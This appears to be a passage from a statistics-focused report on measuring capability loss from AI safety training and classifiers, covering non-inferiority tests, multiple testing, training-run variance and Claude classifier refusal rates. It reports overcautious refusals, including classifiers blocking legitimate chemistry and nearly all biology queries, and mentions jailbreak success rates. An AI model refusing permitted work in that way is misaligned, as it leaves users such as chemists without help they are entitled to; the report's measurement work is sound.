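OpenAI's GPT-4 report found that post-training left the average exam score stable but made calibration significantly worse on part of MMLU, where the model had been well calibrated before. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) measured both accuracy and calibration in seven open-weight models, comparing each base model with its released instruction-tuned version. These are the results on MMLU-Pro.

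| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.2% | 14.2% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4% | 39.8% | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7% | 28.1% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1% | 32.8% | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |

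Average accuracy across the seven models was 33.6% before and 33.7% after, while average calibration error rose from 0.04 to 0.51. On GPQA, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90% without a matching gain in accuracy. The released versions had gone through several kinds of training, so the comparison cannot show how much of the damage came from safety training.

Hu and colleagues recovered some of the lost calibration by averaging the weights of the two versions. An even mix of the two Gemma-3-12B models cut the calibration error from 0.53 to 0.27 and raised accuracy to 44.1%. However, the mix also lost much of what the training had achieved. Its safety score on ToxiGen, a test of toxic output, fell from 86 to 43, the same as the base model's, and its instruction-following score fell from 77% to 48%.

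Few developers report this kind of loss. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked public reports for nine recent model releases and found that none included calibration. They also note that a model's internal probabilities can be well calibrated when the confidence it expresses in words is not, or the reverse. Users usually see only the words, so a developer should state which kind of confidence it tested.

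Calibration error is awkward to test because it depends on how answers are grouped by confidence and is not a simple average over questions. It can also be zero for a model that gives every answer the same confidence, if that confidence equals its overall accuracy. The Brier score is easier to test because it is the average, over questions, of the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). The analyst can subtract one version's squared gap from the other's on each question and apply the usual non-inferiority test to the average difference. The Brier score also reflects accuracy, so the analyst should report accuracy alongside it.

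### When every benchmark must pass

Yuan's plan allowed the claim that training preserved all the tested capabilities only if all three tasks passed. It did not correct for running three tests, and did not need to. The claim is false if training lowered the score on any benchmark by the margin or more. The developer would then make the claim only if that benchmark passed its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the other benchmarks to pass as well cannot raise this risk, however many there are and however closely their results are correlated.

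Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. With margins m₁ to m_K, the null hypothesis is that d_k ≤ −m_k for at least one benchmark k. Rejecting it requires rejecting d_k ≤ −m_k for every benchmark, each at the full significance level. TOST is an intersection-union test with two parts. Berger's *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (1982) applies the method to product inspection, where a product is acceptable only if each of several measurements meets its own standard. The buyer's risk of accepting a bad product is then exactly the level chosen in advance.

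Requiring every test to pass lowers overall power. If an intervention causes no loss and each of ten independent tests has 80% power, all ten pass only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the time. For 80% power overall, each test needs power of 0.8^(1/10), or 97.8%. In the formula from the compression audit, this raises z_power from 0.842 to 2.013, which multiplies the required number of questions by (3.658/2.487)², or about 2.2.

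The table assumes a two-point margin, a discordance rate of 0.14, a true difference of zero and independent non-inferiority tests at the 5% level.

| Benchmarks | Chance that all pass at 80% power each | Power each needs for 80% overall | Questions per benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80.0% | 2,160 |
| 3 | 51% | 92.8% | 3,380 |
| 5 | 33% | 95.6% | 3,940 |
| 10 | 11% | 97.8% | 4,680 |
| 28 | 0.2% | 99.2% | 5,760 |

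Benchmarks with separate questions have nearly independent sampling errors, so the table is a reasonable guide. If the results were positively correlated, for example because one unlucky training run lowered several scores together, a joint pass would be more likely than the table shows.

A small true loss on one benchmark can matter more than the number of benchmarks. With ten benchmarks of 4,680 questions each, a true loss of one point (half the margin) on one of them cuts the chance of passing all ten from 80% to about 47%.

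A joint pass gives one verdict for all the benchmarks together. A developer who also wants an interval for each benchmark, with 95% confidence that all of them are correct, needs wider intervals. *Simultaneous inference of correlated marginal tests using intersection-union or union-intersection test principle* (2021) compares the intersection-union rule with a method that supplies such intervals. It finds that the loss of power from using those intervals can be acceptable, depending on the number of tests, their correlation and the pattern of true effects.

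### Benchmarks picked from the results

The calculation changes if some benchmarks fail and the developer names the ones that passed. If the true loss on each of ten benchmarks were exactly at the margin, a developer who didn't correct for multiple tests would have a 40% chance of finding at least one that passed by luck. Drug trials have the same problem when success on any one of several endpoints counts as success for the whole trial, which *Multiple Testing Problems in Pharmaceutical Statistics* (2010) treats as a prototypical multiple testing problem. Dmitrienko, D'Agostino and Huque explain that investigators need to adjust for multiple tests to draw conclusions about individual hypotheses without inflating the error rate.

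The simplest adjustment is Bonferroni's, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, K. Holm's method offers the same protection and never rejects fewer hypotheses. The analyst sorts the p values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/K, the next with 0.05/(K − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p value that exceeds its threshold.

Suppose the non-inferiority tests on five benchmarks give p values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.014, 0.030 and 0.20. Holm's thresholds are 0.010, 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the developer can claim non-inferiority on the first three benchmarks. Bonferroni would allow the claim only on the first, and testing without a correction would allow it on the first four.

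After Yuan's joint claim failed, the claim that training preserved extraction became one of this kind. It needed a correction for three tasks, which Yuan did not apply. Extraction would have passed easily even with the correction, because its estimate was more than five standard errors from the nearer edge of the margin.

### A correction that favors the developer

A developer might know that running many tests calls for a correction, but apply it to the wrong tests. Suppose it runs an ordinary test for a difference on each of ten benchmarks, applies a Bonferroni correction, finds nothing significant and reports no loss of capability. The correction made that claim easier to reach, because it raised the evidence needed to call any loss significant.

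With a two-sided test at the 5% level, a Bonferroni correction for ten tests raises the loss needed for significance from 1.96 to 2.81 standard errors. With 2,164 questions per benchmark and a discordance rate of 0.14, that threshold rises from 1.6 to 2.3 percentage points. The correction reduces the chance of detecting a true two-point loss on one benchmark from about 70% to about 37%, and adding more benchmarks would lower it further.

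The correction is appropriate when someone claims that training damaged a particular capability, or has to choose which of many apparent drops to investigate. When a developer claims that training reduced no capability, the correction only makes a real loss easier to miss.

Applying Bonferroni to ten non-inferiority tests when all ten must pass is a less harmful mistake. The claim is still sound, but the developer needs about 57% more questions to keep 80% power, and the correction adds no protection the developer needs.

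### Averages, fixed orders and the worst case

A pooled average is the endpoint that needs by far the fewest questions. With the same margin and discordance rate, showing that the average loss across ten benchmarks is under two points takes about 2,160 questions in total, while showing that the loss is under two points on every benchmark takes about 46,800. But a developer who uses the average accepts trade-offs between tasks. An average loss just under two points could consist of a loss of almost 20 points on one benchmark and no change on the other nine.

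Averaging across benchmarks may be acceptable if the weights reflect what users do. Ouyang and colleagues found that open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of their customers' prompts, while classification and question answering, the tasks most common in public benchmarks, made up about 18%. An equal average of public benchmarks would therefore have matched few of those customers' experience. Even with good weights, people who use a model for one task gain nothing from an improvement in another.

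As a compromise, the developer can test the benchmarks in a fixed order. It ranks them before seeing any results, tests each in turn at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. It can then claim that the loss is smaller than the margin on every benchmark that passed, without correcting for multiple tests. The chance of making any false claim is at most 5%, because the developer would first have to wrongly pass the earliest benchmark in the order whose true loss reaches the margin.

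The order of testing can decide which claims stand. If Yuan had tested extraction first, then JSON and routing, the claim for extraction would have stood. Starting with routing would have allowed no claim. A developer could put the benchmark it is most likely to pass first, so readers have reason to ask whether the order reflects importance to users. Dmitrienko and colleagues recommend choosing an adjustment partly by whether the objectives have a natural order, which many sets of benchmarks lack.

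A worst-case rule requires the largest loss on any benchmark to be below the margin m. Applying it to the largest observed drop is misleading, because the worst of many noisy estimates tends to exaggerate the true loss. If true accuracy were unchanged on ten benchmarks of 2,164 questions each, the largest observed drop would still average about 1.2 points. The developer should instead take the lowest lower limit among the benchmarks' 90% intervals and check that it is above −m. If it is, every benchmark has passed, so the rule is equivalent to the intersection-union test when all the margins are equal.

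That lowest limit is useful even without a declared margin, because it bounds the largest true loss with 95% confidence. For GPT-4's exams, it is roughly −29 points, from the 30-question microeconomics exam. The comparison therefore gives fairly good evidence that the average changed little, but almost no evidence that performance held up on every exam.

A developer can also limit both the average loss and the loss on each benchmark, for example to under two points on average and under five points on every benchmark. Because both conditions must hold, neither needs a correction for multiple testing. At a discordance rate of 0.14, ten benchmarks of about 750 questions each would give 80% power if the intervention had no effect. The developer would have to justify the five-point margin to the people who depend on the task where performance falls most.

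## Safety training of reasoning models: small tests and single training runs

A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, which improves its results in mathematics and science. Researchers usually test reasoning ability on very hard benchmarks, some with fewer than 200 questions. They also tend to apply a training method once and report on the resulting model. Small tests can miss a moderate loss of reasoning ability, and a single training run gives little evidence of what the same method would do in another run.

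### The loss measured in Safety Tax

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked in *Safety Tax* whether safety training can make a reasoning model safer without weakening its reasoning. They used three open-weight models with 32 billion parameters: s1.1-32B, LIMO-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. All three started as the same chat model, Qwen-32B-instruct, and became more harmful when trained to reason. s1.1-32B gave harmful answers to 60.4% of 1,000 test prompts, compared with 16.7% for the chat model.

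The researchers then trained each reasoning model on one of two safety datasets of 1,000 examples. In DirectRefusal, every harmful question comes with a refusal and the same one-line thought, "I should not answer this question!" The SafeChain examples contain long reasoning about the request before the refusal. The table shows the results for s1.1. AIME24 is a mathematics contest for American high-school students, GPQA Diamond is a subset of GPQA's science questions, and MATH500 is a set of harder mathematics problems.

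| Test | Before safety training | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (30 questions) | 40.0% | 13.3% | 30.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (198) | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% |
| MATH500 (500) | 91.6% | 48.8% | 87.4% |
| Average accuracy | 63.4% | 32.5% | 56.3% |
| Harmful answers (1,000 prompts) | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but cut average accuracy by 31 points, leaving it below the original chat model's 40.8%. That loss is too large to reasonably attribute to chance.

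SafeChain's effect is harder to judge. The model lost 3 correct answers on AIME24, 14 on GPQA Diamond and 21 on MATH500. If the scores before and after come from independent samples, the average loss across the three benchmarks is 7.1 points, with a 90% interval from −14.4 to +0.2. Weighting all 728 questions equally gives a loss of 5.2 points, with an interval from −8.8 to −1.6. The loss is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

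On GPQA Diamond, DirectRefusal lowered the scores of the other two models by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered LIMO's score by 8.1 points without making it safer, as its rate of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. The DeepSeek model lost only 1.0 point. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because a related DeepSeek model generated SafeChain's reasoning, so the examples resembled the model's own output. That is plausible, but with 198 questions, a six-point gap between two models' losses could easily be chance.

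### Methods that promise a smaller loss

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested that suggestion in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* by having the model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before it was trained on them. For s1.1-7B, a smaller version of s1.1, ordinary training on DirectRefusal cut average accuracy on four benchmarks from 57.8% to 18.5%. With the rewritten examples, accuracy fell only to 48.7%. Rewriting also helped with two other datasets, where accuracy ended at 44.1% and 42.3%.

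A loss of 9 to 15 points therefore remained, and the paper presents the method as a way to reduce the loss, not remove it. The size of the loss also depended heavily on the benchmark. After training on the rewritten DirectRefusal examples, the model answered four fewer GPQA questions correctly, a drop of two points that a developer could have called negligible, but its MATH500 score fell by 15.8 points.

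Before any safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, half the 57.4% of an ordinary chat model of the same size. The limit of 5,000 tokens (word fragments) for reasoning and answer together may be one cause, since it would lower the score of a model that reasons at length. If so, part of any measured change in score could come from longer or shorter reasoning rather than from ability.

In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained three DeepSeek reasoning models on DirectRefusal. They found that low-rank adaptation (LoRA) matched the safety of ordinary training while keeping reasoning "close to" the original. LoRA restricts how a model can change by freezing its original weights and training a small set of additional ones. Xue and Mirzasoleiman acknowledge slight drops in some cases, including the 14-billion-parameter model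 on programming and the 8-billion-parameter model on AIME. The main text sets no margin for what counts as close.

*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) introduces PreSafe, which trains a model to decide whether a request is safe before it starts reasoning. The paper concludes that PreSafe effectively preserves reasoning, based on the same three benchmarks as Safety Tax and one answer per question. A rival method, R2D, showed a consistent loss on these benchmarks, so the evaluation could detect some losses, but it might have missed a smaller one. *ThinkSafe* (2026), in which the model generates its own safety examples, reports a favorable trade-off between safety and reasoning, which could still include some loss of reasoning.

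These papers disagree on what counts as avoiding the safety tax. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the tax as any fall in reasoning performance. That works as a definition of the true loss, but it is a poor rule for judging observed scores. On 198 questions with a discordance rate of 0.2, a model with a true loss of two points would match or beat its baseline more than a quarter of the time, and so appear to have avoided the tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) is more cautious than most of the papers that propose methods, noting that earlier remedies still left a slight loss.

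### What a small test can resolve

The sample-size formula from the compression audit can be solved for the smallest margin that a test of a given size can support. The next table assumes a discordance rate of 0.2, a true difference of zero, 80% power and a 5% significance level.

| Test | Questions | Non-inferiority margin, in points | Equivalence margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 30 | 20.3 | 23.9 |
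| A test of 100 questions | 100 | 11.1 | 13.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 7.9 | 9.3 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The non-inferiority column also gives roughly the smallest loss that an ordinary one-sided test would detect 80% of the time. SafeChain's losses of 10.0, 7.1 and 4.2 points in s1.1 are all below the corresponding values. An evaluation on the same three benchmarks, with one answer per question, would therefore often fail to detect losses as large as SafeChain's. It would detect a three-point loss about 10% of the time on AIME24, 24% on GPQA Diamond and 44% on MATH500.

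The assumed discordance rate of 0.2 is probably too high for MATH500, where both versions of s1.1 scored near 90%. At a rate of 0.1, 500 questions would support a margin of 3.5 points.

An equal average of the three benchmarks gives AIME24's 30 questions a third of the weight, so the smallest margin it can support is about 7.4 points. MATH500 alone can support a smaller one. Pooling all 728 questions would reduce the margin to 4.1 points, but MATH500 would then have more than two-thirds of the weight.

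In 2026, *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* used equivalence tests to compare three pairs of measurement conditions on GPQA Diamond, with a preregistered margin of 0.015 on the Brier score. The study was about measuring a model's calibration, not safety training, but it ran into this limit too. All three comparisons were inconclusive with 198 questions. In the comparison that changed the temperature, the interval excluded zero, which showed the direction of the difference but not whether it was small enough to ignore. With that many questions, 80% power at that margin would require the difference in squared error to have a standard deviation across questions of no more than about 0.07.

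The normal approximation behind these calculations is also less accurate for very small tests. At a discordance rate of 0.2, two versions disagree on about six of AIME24's 30 questions. With exactly six disagreements, McNemar's one-sided test reaches the 5% level only if all six are losses (p = 0.016). Five losses and one gain give p = 0.11.

If the two versions agree on every question, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, so the developer would pass at any margin. But with no disagreements in 30 independent questions, the true disagreement rate could be as high as 9.5% at the 95% confidence level, and all of those disagreements could be losses in accuracy.

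Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations in which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. They found similar failures when comparing two models on the same questions and when questions came in groups.

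For a single accuracy, they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. With S correct answers out of N and a uniform prior, the Bayesian interval comes from a Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) distribution. For paired comparisons, they recommend a Bayesian model that allows for the correlation between the two versions' answers. These methods give more reliable intervals, but AIME24 has so few questions that a comparison on it will have a wide interval under any sound method, and the choice of prior can affect that interval noticeably.

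### Repeated answers to the same question

Researchers often compensate for a small benchmark by having the model answer each question several times. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains what this achieves by separating two sources of error. One is the choice of questions, since the model might have scored higher or lower on another set. The other is randomness in the answers, since a model that samples its words can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

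For a comparison of two versions on n questions, with K answers per question from each version, the squared standard error is

SE² = (ω² + σ²/K) / n.

Here ω² measures how much the true difference between the versions varies from question to question, and σ² is the combined randomness of their answers. With one answer per question and equal accuracy, ω² + σ² is the discordance rate. Sampling more answers per question reduces only the σ² part.

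Suppose the discordance rate is 0.2, with 0.05 from lasting differences between the versions and 0.15 from random variation in answers. Sampling eight answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest margin that AIME24 can support from 20 points to about 12. An analyst who treated the 240 answers as separate questions would get 7 points, which is too small. Even with unlimited answers per question, the margin would not fall below about 10 points.

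Xue and Mirzasoleiman used eight answers per question. Under the same assumptions, their test could support a margin of about 12 points on AIME and 5 points on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems. These margins are small enough to show that LoRA avoids collapses like the one DirectRefusal caused in s1.1, but they can't rule out a loss of several points, such as the slight drops they mention.

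In Miller's example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. These figures use ω² = 1/9, but the example assumes question difficulties spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between the models, which gives ω² = 1/12. With that value, the smallest detectable difference falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points, and even unlimited answers would reduce it only to 5.7.

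Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model answers the same way every time, cannot replace repeated answers. In another of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At the normal temperature, the choice of questions contributes 1/12 to the variance per question and random answers contribute 1/6. At zero temperature, each question becomes always right or always wrong, and the choice of questions contributes the whole 1/4. The total is unchanged, but repeating the questions can no longer reduce any of it. The developer would also be testing the model at a setting its users may not have.

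A claim about mathematical ability has to include the uncertainty from the choice of questions (ω²), because people mainly use models for questions other than the 30 in the 2024 AIME. Someone who cares only about those 30 could ignore ω² and settle the comparison by repetition alone. That would be reasonable for a fixed list of tasks that a company runs every day.

### Questions that resemble each other

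Many benchmarks contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage or the same problem in ten languages. A model that misreads the passage may get every question about it wrong, so the later questions in a group add less information than the first. If each group has m questions and the correlation between results in the same group is ρ, the variance is multiplied by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

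Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller compared standard errors that correctly allow for these groups with ones that ignore them. Allowing for the groups made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems translated into several languages. DROP's 9,622 questions therefore gave about as much precision as 1,040 independent ones, and MGSM's 2,500 gave about as much as 700. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error was only 1.10 times as large.

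Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on grade-school mathematics problems generated from templates. Across draws of 100 problems, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With a correlation of 0.74 between problems from the same template, the design effect is 7.7, so 100 problems from ten templates are worth about 13 independent ones. Ordinary 95% intervals, which assume independent problems, contained the true score only 51% of the time.

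The correlation is much lower on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software tasks from 12 code repositories. On that benchmark, 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 drawn at random. The best response is to use many sources, because a few are not enough to estimate reliably how much sources differ. In the ten-template test, resampling whole templates raised coverage only to 85%. Qiu got closer to 95% by estimating the correlation from earlier results on other questions and using it to widen the intervals.

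These figures concern a single model's score. In a paired comparison, the standard error depends on whether the losses are concentrated in groups of related questions, such as those on the same passage. If both versions score poorly on the same passages, most of that correlation cancels when the analyst subtracts one score from the other. But safety training might make a model refuse every question on one biology passage, and those losses would be strongly correlated. The developer should therefore compute the standard error from the total difference in each group.

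### A claim about a model and a claim about a recipe

The claim that a model reasons as well as it did before safety training is about one finished set of weights, whereas the claim that LoRA preserves reasoning is about a training recipe that can be rerun with a different random seed. The seed determines things like the starting values of newly added weights and the order of the examples, so two runs of the same recipe can produce models of different ability.

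A test of the finished model needs enough questions and answers but only one training run. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, develop non-inferiority tests of this kind for grouped data and explicitly treat the trained model as fixed. This is often the right choice for a developer, because its users will receive the same model it tested. The result no longer applies if the developer retrains the model for the next release.

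A model's benchmark score is also unreliable if the developer used it to pick that model from several. If ten equally good models are each scored with an independent standard error of two points, the highest score will be about three points too high on average. Choosing among checkpoints saved during one run can inflate the score in the same way. In either case, the developer should test the chosen model on new questions.

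For a claim about a recipe, the variance has three parts. With R runs that all answer the same n questions K times each, and a baseline that answers each question R × K times,

SE² = τ²/R + ω²/n + σ²/(nRK),

where τ is the standard deviation of the true effect between runs. More questions reduce the second and third parts but not the first.

Showing non-inferiority at a two-point margin with 80% power requires a standard error of at most 2/2.486, or 0.804 points. With a single run, a τ of 0.8 points nearly reaches this limit by itself. The table shows how additional runs help, assuming one answer per question from each run and, as before, ω² = 0.05 and σ² = 0.15.

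| Training runs | Questions needed if τ is known | Power with unlimited questions if τ must be estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 286,000 | No estimate possible |
| 2 | 3,820 | 42% |
| 3 | 2,310 | 85% |
| 5 | 1,540 | Over 99% |

The values in the last column are lower for two and three runs because so few runs give a very uncertain estimate of the standard deviation, and the t test therefore requires stronger evidence. With five runs, the test can tolerate the error from a realistic number of questions.

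A developer may be unable to afford five full training runs of a large model. It can still make a well-supported claim about the model it has. It could also estimate τ on smaller models, but it would then have to assume that larger ones vary by a similar amount.

### How much training runs differ

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) provides some of the needed evidence. Kumar and colleagues trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters to prefer safe answers, moving from easy examples to hard ones in three stages. They ran both this method and standard preference training with three seeds per model. The table gives accuracy on two general benchmarks, with the standard deviation between runs.

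| Model and benchmark | Standard training | Staged training | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, MMLU | 59.9 ± 0.3 | 57.9 ± 0.3 | −2.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 71.0 ± 0.1 | 70.1 ± 0.0 | −0.9 |
| Yi-1.5-9B, MMLU | 62.9 ± 0.1 | 59.9 ± 0.6 | −3.0 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, HellaSwag | 59.7 ± 1.3 | 56.5 ± 1.7 | −3.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, HellaSwag | 79.1 ± 0.2 | 80.0 ± 0.1 | +0.9 |
| Yi-1.5-9B, HellaSwag | 70.1 ± 0.8 | 70.3 ± 0.5 | +0.2 |

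According to the abstract, staged training preserves general capabilities, but an appendix reports a loss of one to three points on a single benchmark. All three models lost more on MMLU than differences between runs and the choice of questions would readily explain. With a two-point margin, only Qwen3 could pass on MMLU, because LLaMA's estimated loss equals the margin and Yi's exceeds it. These losses may be acceptable, since harmful answers to unfamiliar prompts fell from 23.5% to 9.9% on average.

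The comparison is with models given standard safety training, not with the models before any safety training, so it does not measure the total loss of capability. The results also differ between models, so even many runs on one model would not establish how the recipe affects others.

Pooling the six standard deviations for each benchmark gives about 0.3 points on MMLU and 1.0 on HellaSwag, so the 0.8 used above is realistic. Each individual standard deviation is unreliable because it comes from only three runs. With that few, an observed value of 0.3 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.16 to 1.9. The intervals in Yuan's preference-training study, which used eight runs, imply larger standard deviations of about 1.6 points on the JSON task, 2.3 on extraction and 8.2 on routing, the task with the 30-point loss. A developer who assumes a small τ because runs agree on one benchmark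 could therefore be badly wrong about another.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found large differences between runs in safety rather than capability. They fine-tuned two small models on harmless instructions, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and tested the resulting models on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another. Some of that gap comes from sampling answers at a temperature of 0.7, which also made scores vary when a single model was tested repeatedly. The seeds still produced different scores at a temperature of zero.

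A single training run can therefore mislead about both safety and capability. If a developer compares one run of a new safety method with one run of an old one, a lucky seed could make the new method look safer, less harmful to capability, or both.

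## Safety classifiers on Claude: what refusals cost users

Because a safety classifier does not change the model's weights, the loss to users is in helpfulness, which developers usually measure by counting refusals. Anthropic has published such counts for its Claude models since 2025. Whether they show that the loss is negligible depends on whose requests the company includes and what it counts as a refusal.

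### Nineteen conversations in 5,000

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a pair of classifiers that screen what users send to Claude and what Claude writes back. The version they tested for everyday use targets only material on chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to under 5%, and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The accompanying blog post, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes this rise as not statistically significant.

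A rise of 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 conversations is 19 more refusals. The post's error bars are separate binomial intervals for the two refusal rates, which suggests that Anthropic compared the rates as if they came from independent samples. In that comparison, 19 more refusals are not statistically significant if the two rates average more than about 1%.

These classifiers cannot make Claude answer a request that it would otherwise refuse. So if the researchers scored both systems on the same conversations and the same answers, all 19 changes were from an answer to a refusal, and McNemar's test gives a one-sided p value of 0.5¹⁹, or about 0.000002.

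Sharma and colleagues do not state outright that they scored the main sample by generating Claude's answers once and running the classifiers over them. They used this method in a separate test on chemistry questions, where they counted the additional blocks. If they instead generated new answers for the guarded system in the main sample, some of Claude's own refusals could have appeared or disappeared by chance. About 90 conversations would have had to switch between refused and answered for a net rise of 19 refusals not to be significant in a two-sided paired test.

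If the classifiers can only add refusals, a single block proves that the increase is not zero, so the tiny p value is unnecessary. It is more useful to estimate how large the increase could be. With 19 blocks in 5,000 conversations, the one-sided 95% upper limit is about 0.56 percentage points. The system passes a margin of one point but narrowly fails one of half a point, which it would have passed with 16 blocks. If the true rate is 0.38%, a developer would need about 20,000 conversations for an 80% chance of showing that it is below 0.5%.

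Half a point is a natural margin here because the researchers used a similar figure themselves. They chose the classifiers' thresholds, the scores above which the system blocks, to catch as many jailbreaks as possible within three limits on false positives:

- at most 0.5 points of added false positives on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs;
- at most 5% false positives on WildChat conversations with a single question;
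- at most 5 points of added false positives on OR-Bench, a test of needless refusals.

These limits are the closest thing in the paper to a declared margin, but the researchers applied them to observed rates while tuning the system and did not test whether the true rate on Claude.ai was below them. They measured the 0.38-point rise on conversations they had not used for tuning, so the choice of thresholds did not bias that figure downward.

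The figure also covers only one subject. When the researchers applied the same improved method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai was about 1.74%. An earlier prototype, which they had tuned to resist attacks, refused about 44% of traffic.

### Chemists and the average user

In a sample of 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, Claude itself refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, nine times the added rate for all traffic. The 90% interval for the added rate in chemistry runs from about 2.5% to 4.5%, so a system that stays within a one-point margin across all traffic clearly exceeds it for chemistry.

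The false-positive rate was higher on harder questions, at 1.50% on the chemistry questions in MMLU and 26.05% on the graduate-level ones in GPQA. Sharma and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the difficulty of judging complex technical content, and they found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors. Working chemists probably ask questions more like GPQA's than typical chatbot users do, so the rate for professionals could be well above 3.4%.

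An average over all traffic can hide a total loss for a small group. Suppose professional chemists account for 0.3% of conversations. Blocking all of those conversations would raise the overall refusal rate by only 0.3 percentage points.

A study's estimand is the exact quantity it is designed to estimate. The definition includes the population, so "the added refusal rate in all Claude.ai conversations" and "the added refusal rate in chemists' conversations" are different estimands. The first helps Anthropic decide whether most customers will notice the classifiers, but a chemist choosing a model needs the second.

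If a profession's true added refusal rate were 0.38%, about 1,200 of its conversations would give an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below one percentage point. Finding conversations that represent the profession's work is harder. Sharma and colleagues used a language model to pick out the chemistry conversations, which identifies their subject but not the user's occupation.

### The successor's lower figure

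*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for a redesigned system guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5, measured during a month-long shadow deployment in which the classifiers scored live traffic without blocking anything. The paper calls this substantially lower than the 2025 rate of 0.38%, and a reader could conclude that the new design removed almost 90% of the added refusals.

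The researchers' own comparison of systems shows a smaller improvement. The previous generation refused 0.073% of production traffic, and the new design lowered that rate by about a third. Much of the apparent fall from 0.38% may reflect a stricter limit on refusals. The researchers had tuned the previous-generation system to refuse only 0.1% of WildChat conversations, whereas the 2025 limit for longer conversations allowed an increase of half a percentage point. Two intermediate designs had even lower refusal rates than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but the final system resists attacks better and needs much less computing power.

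The two headline figures may also use different units. The 2025 figure counts conversations, while Cunningham and colleagues define theirs as the proportion of queries refused. If a query is one message and each message has an independent 0.05% chance of being blocked, a conversation with eight messages has about a 0.4% chance of at least one block, which is no improvement on 0.38%. But blocks probably cluster in a few conversations, which would lower the share of conversations affected.

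A month of production traffic should make sampling error negligible, but the figure may not represent everyone the classifiers affect. It would leave out people who had already stopped asking Claude about chemistry, perhaps because earlier classifiers kept blocking them.

### A weaker model instead of a refusal

In June 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two forms with identical weights, Claude Mythos 5 for a few vetted partners and Claude Fable 5 for the public. Fable 5 has additional classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). When one of these classifiers fires in Anthropic's apps, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the app tells the user.

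In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and that, for the time being, most requests related to biology and chemistry would go to Opus 4.8. Two months later, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) said that Anthropic had intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. A near-total block on biology is compatible with a low average because most sessions have nothing to do with biology.

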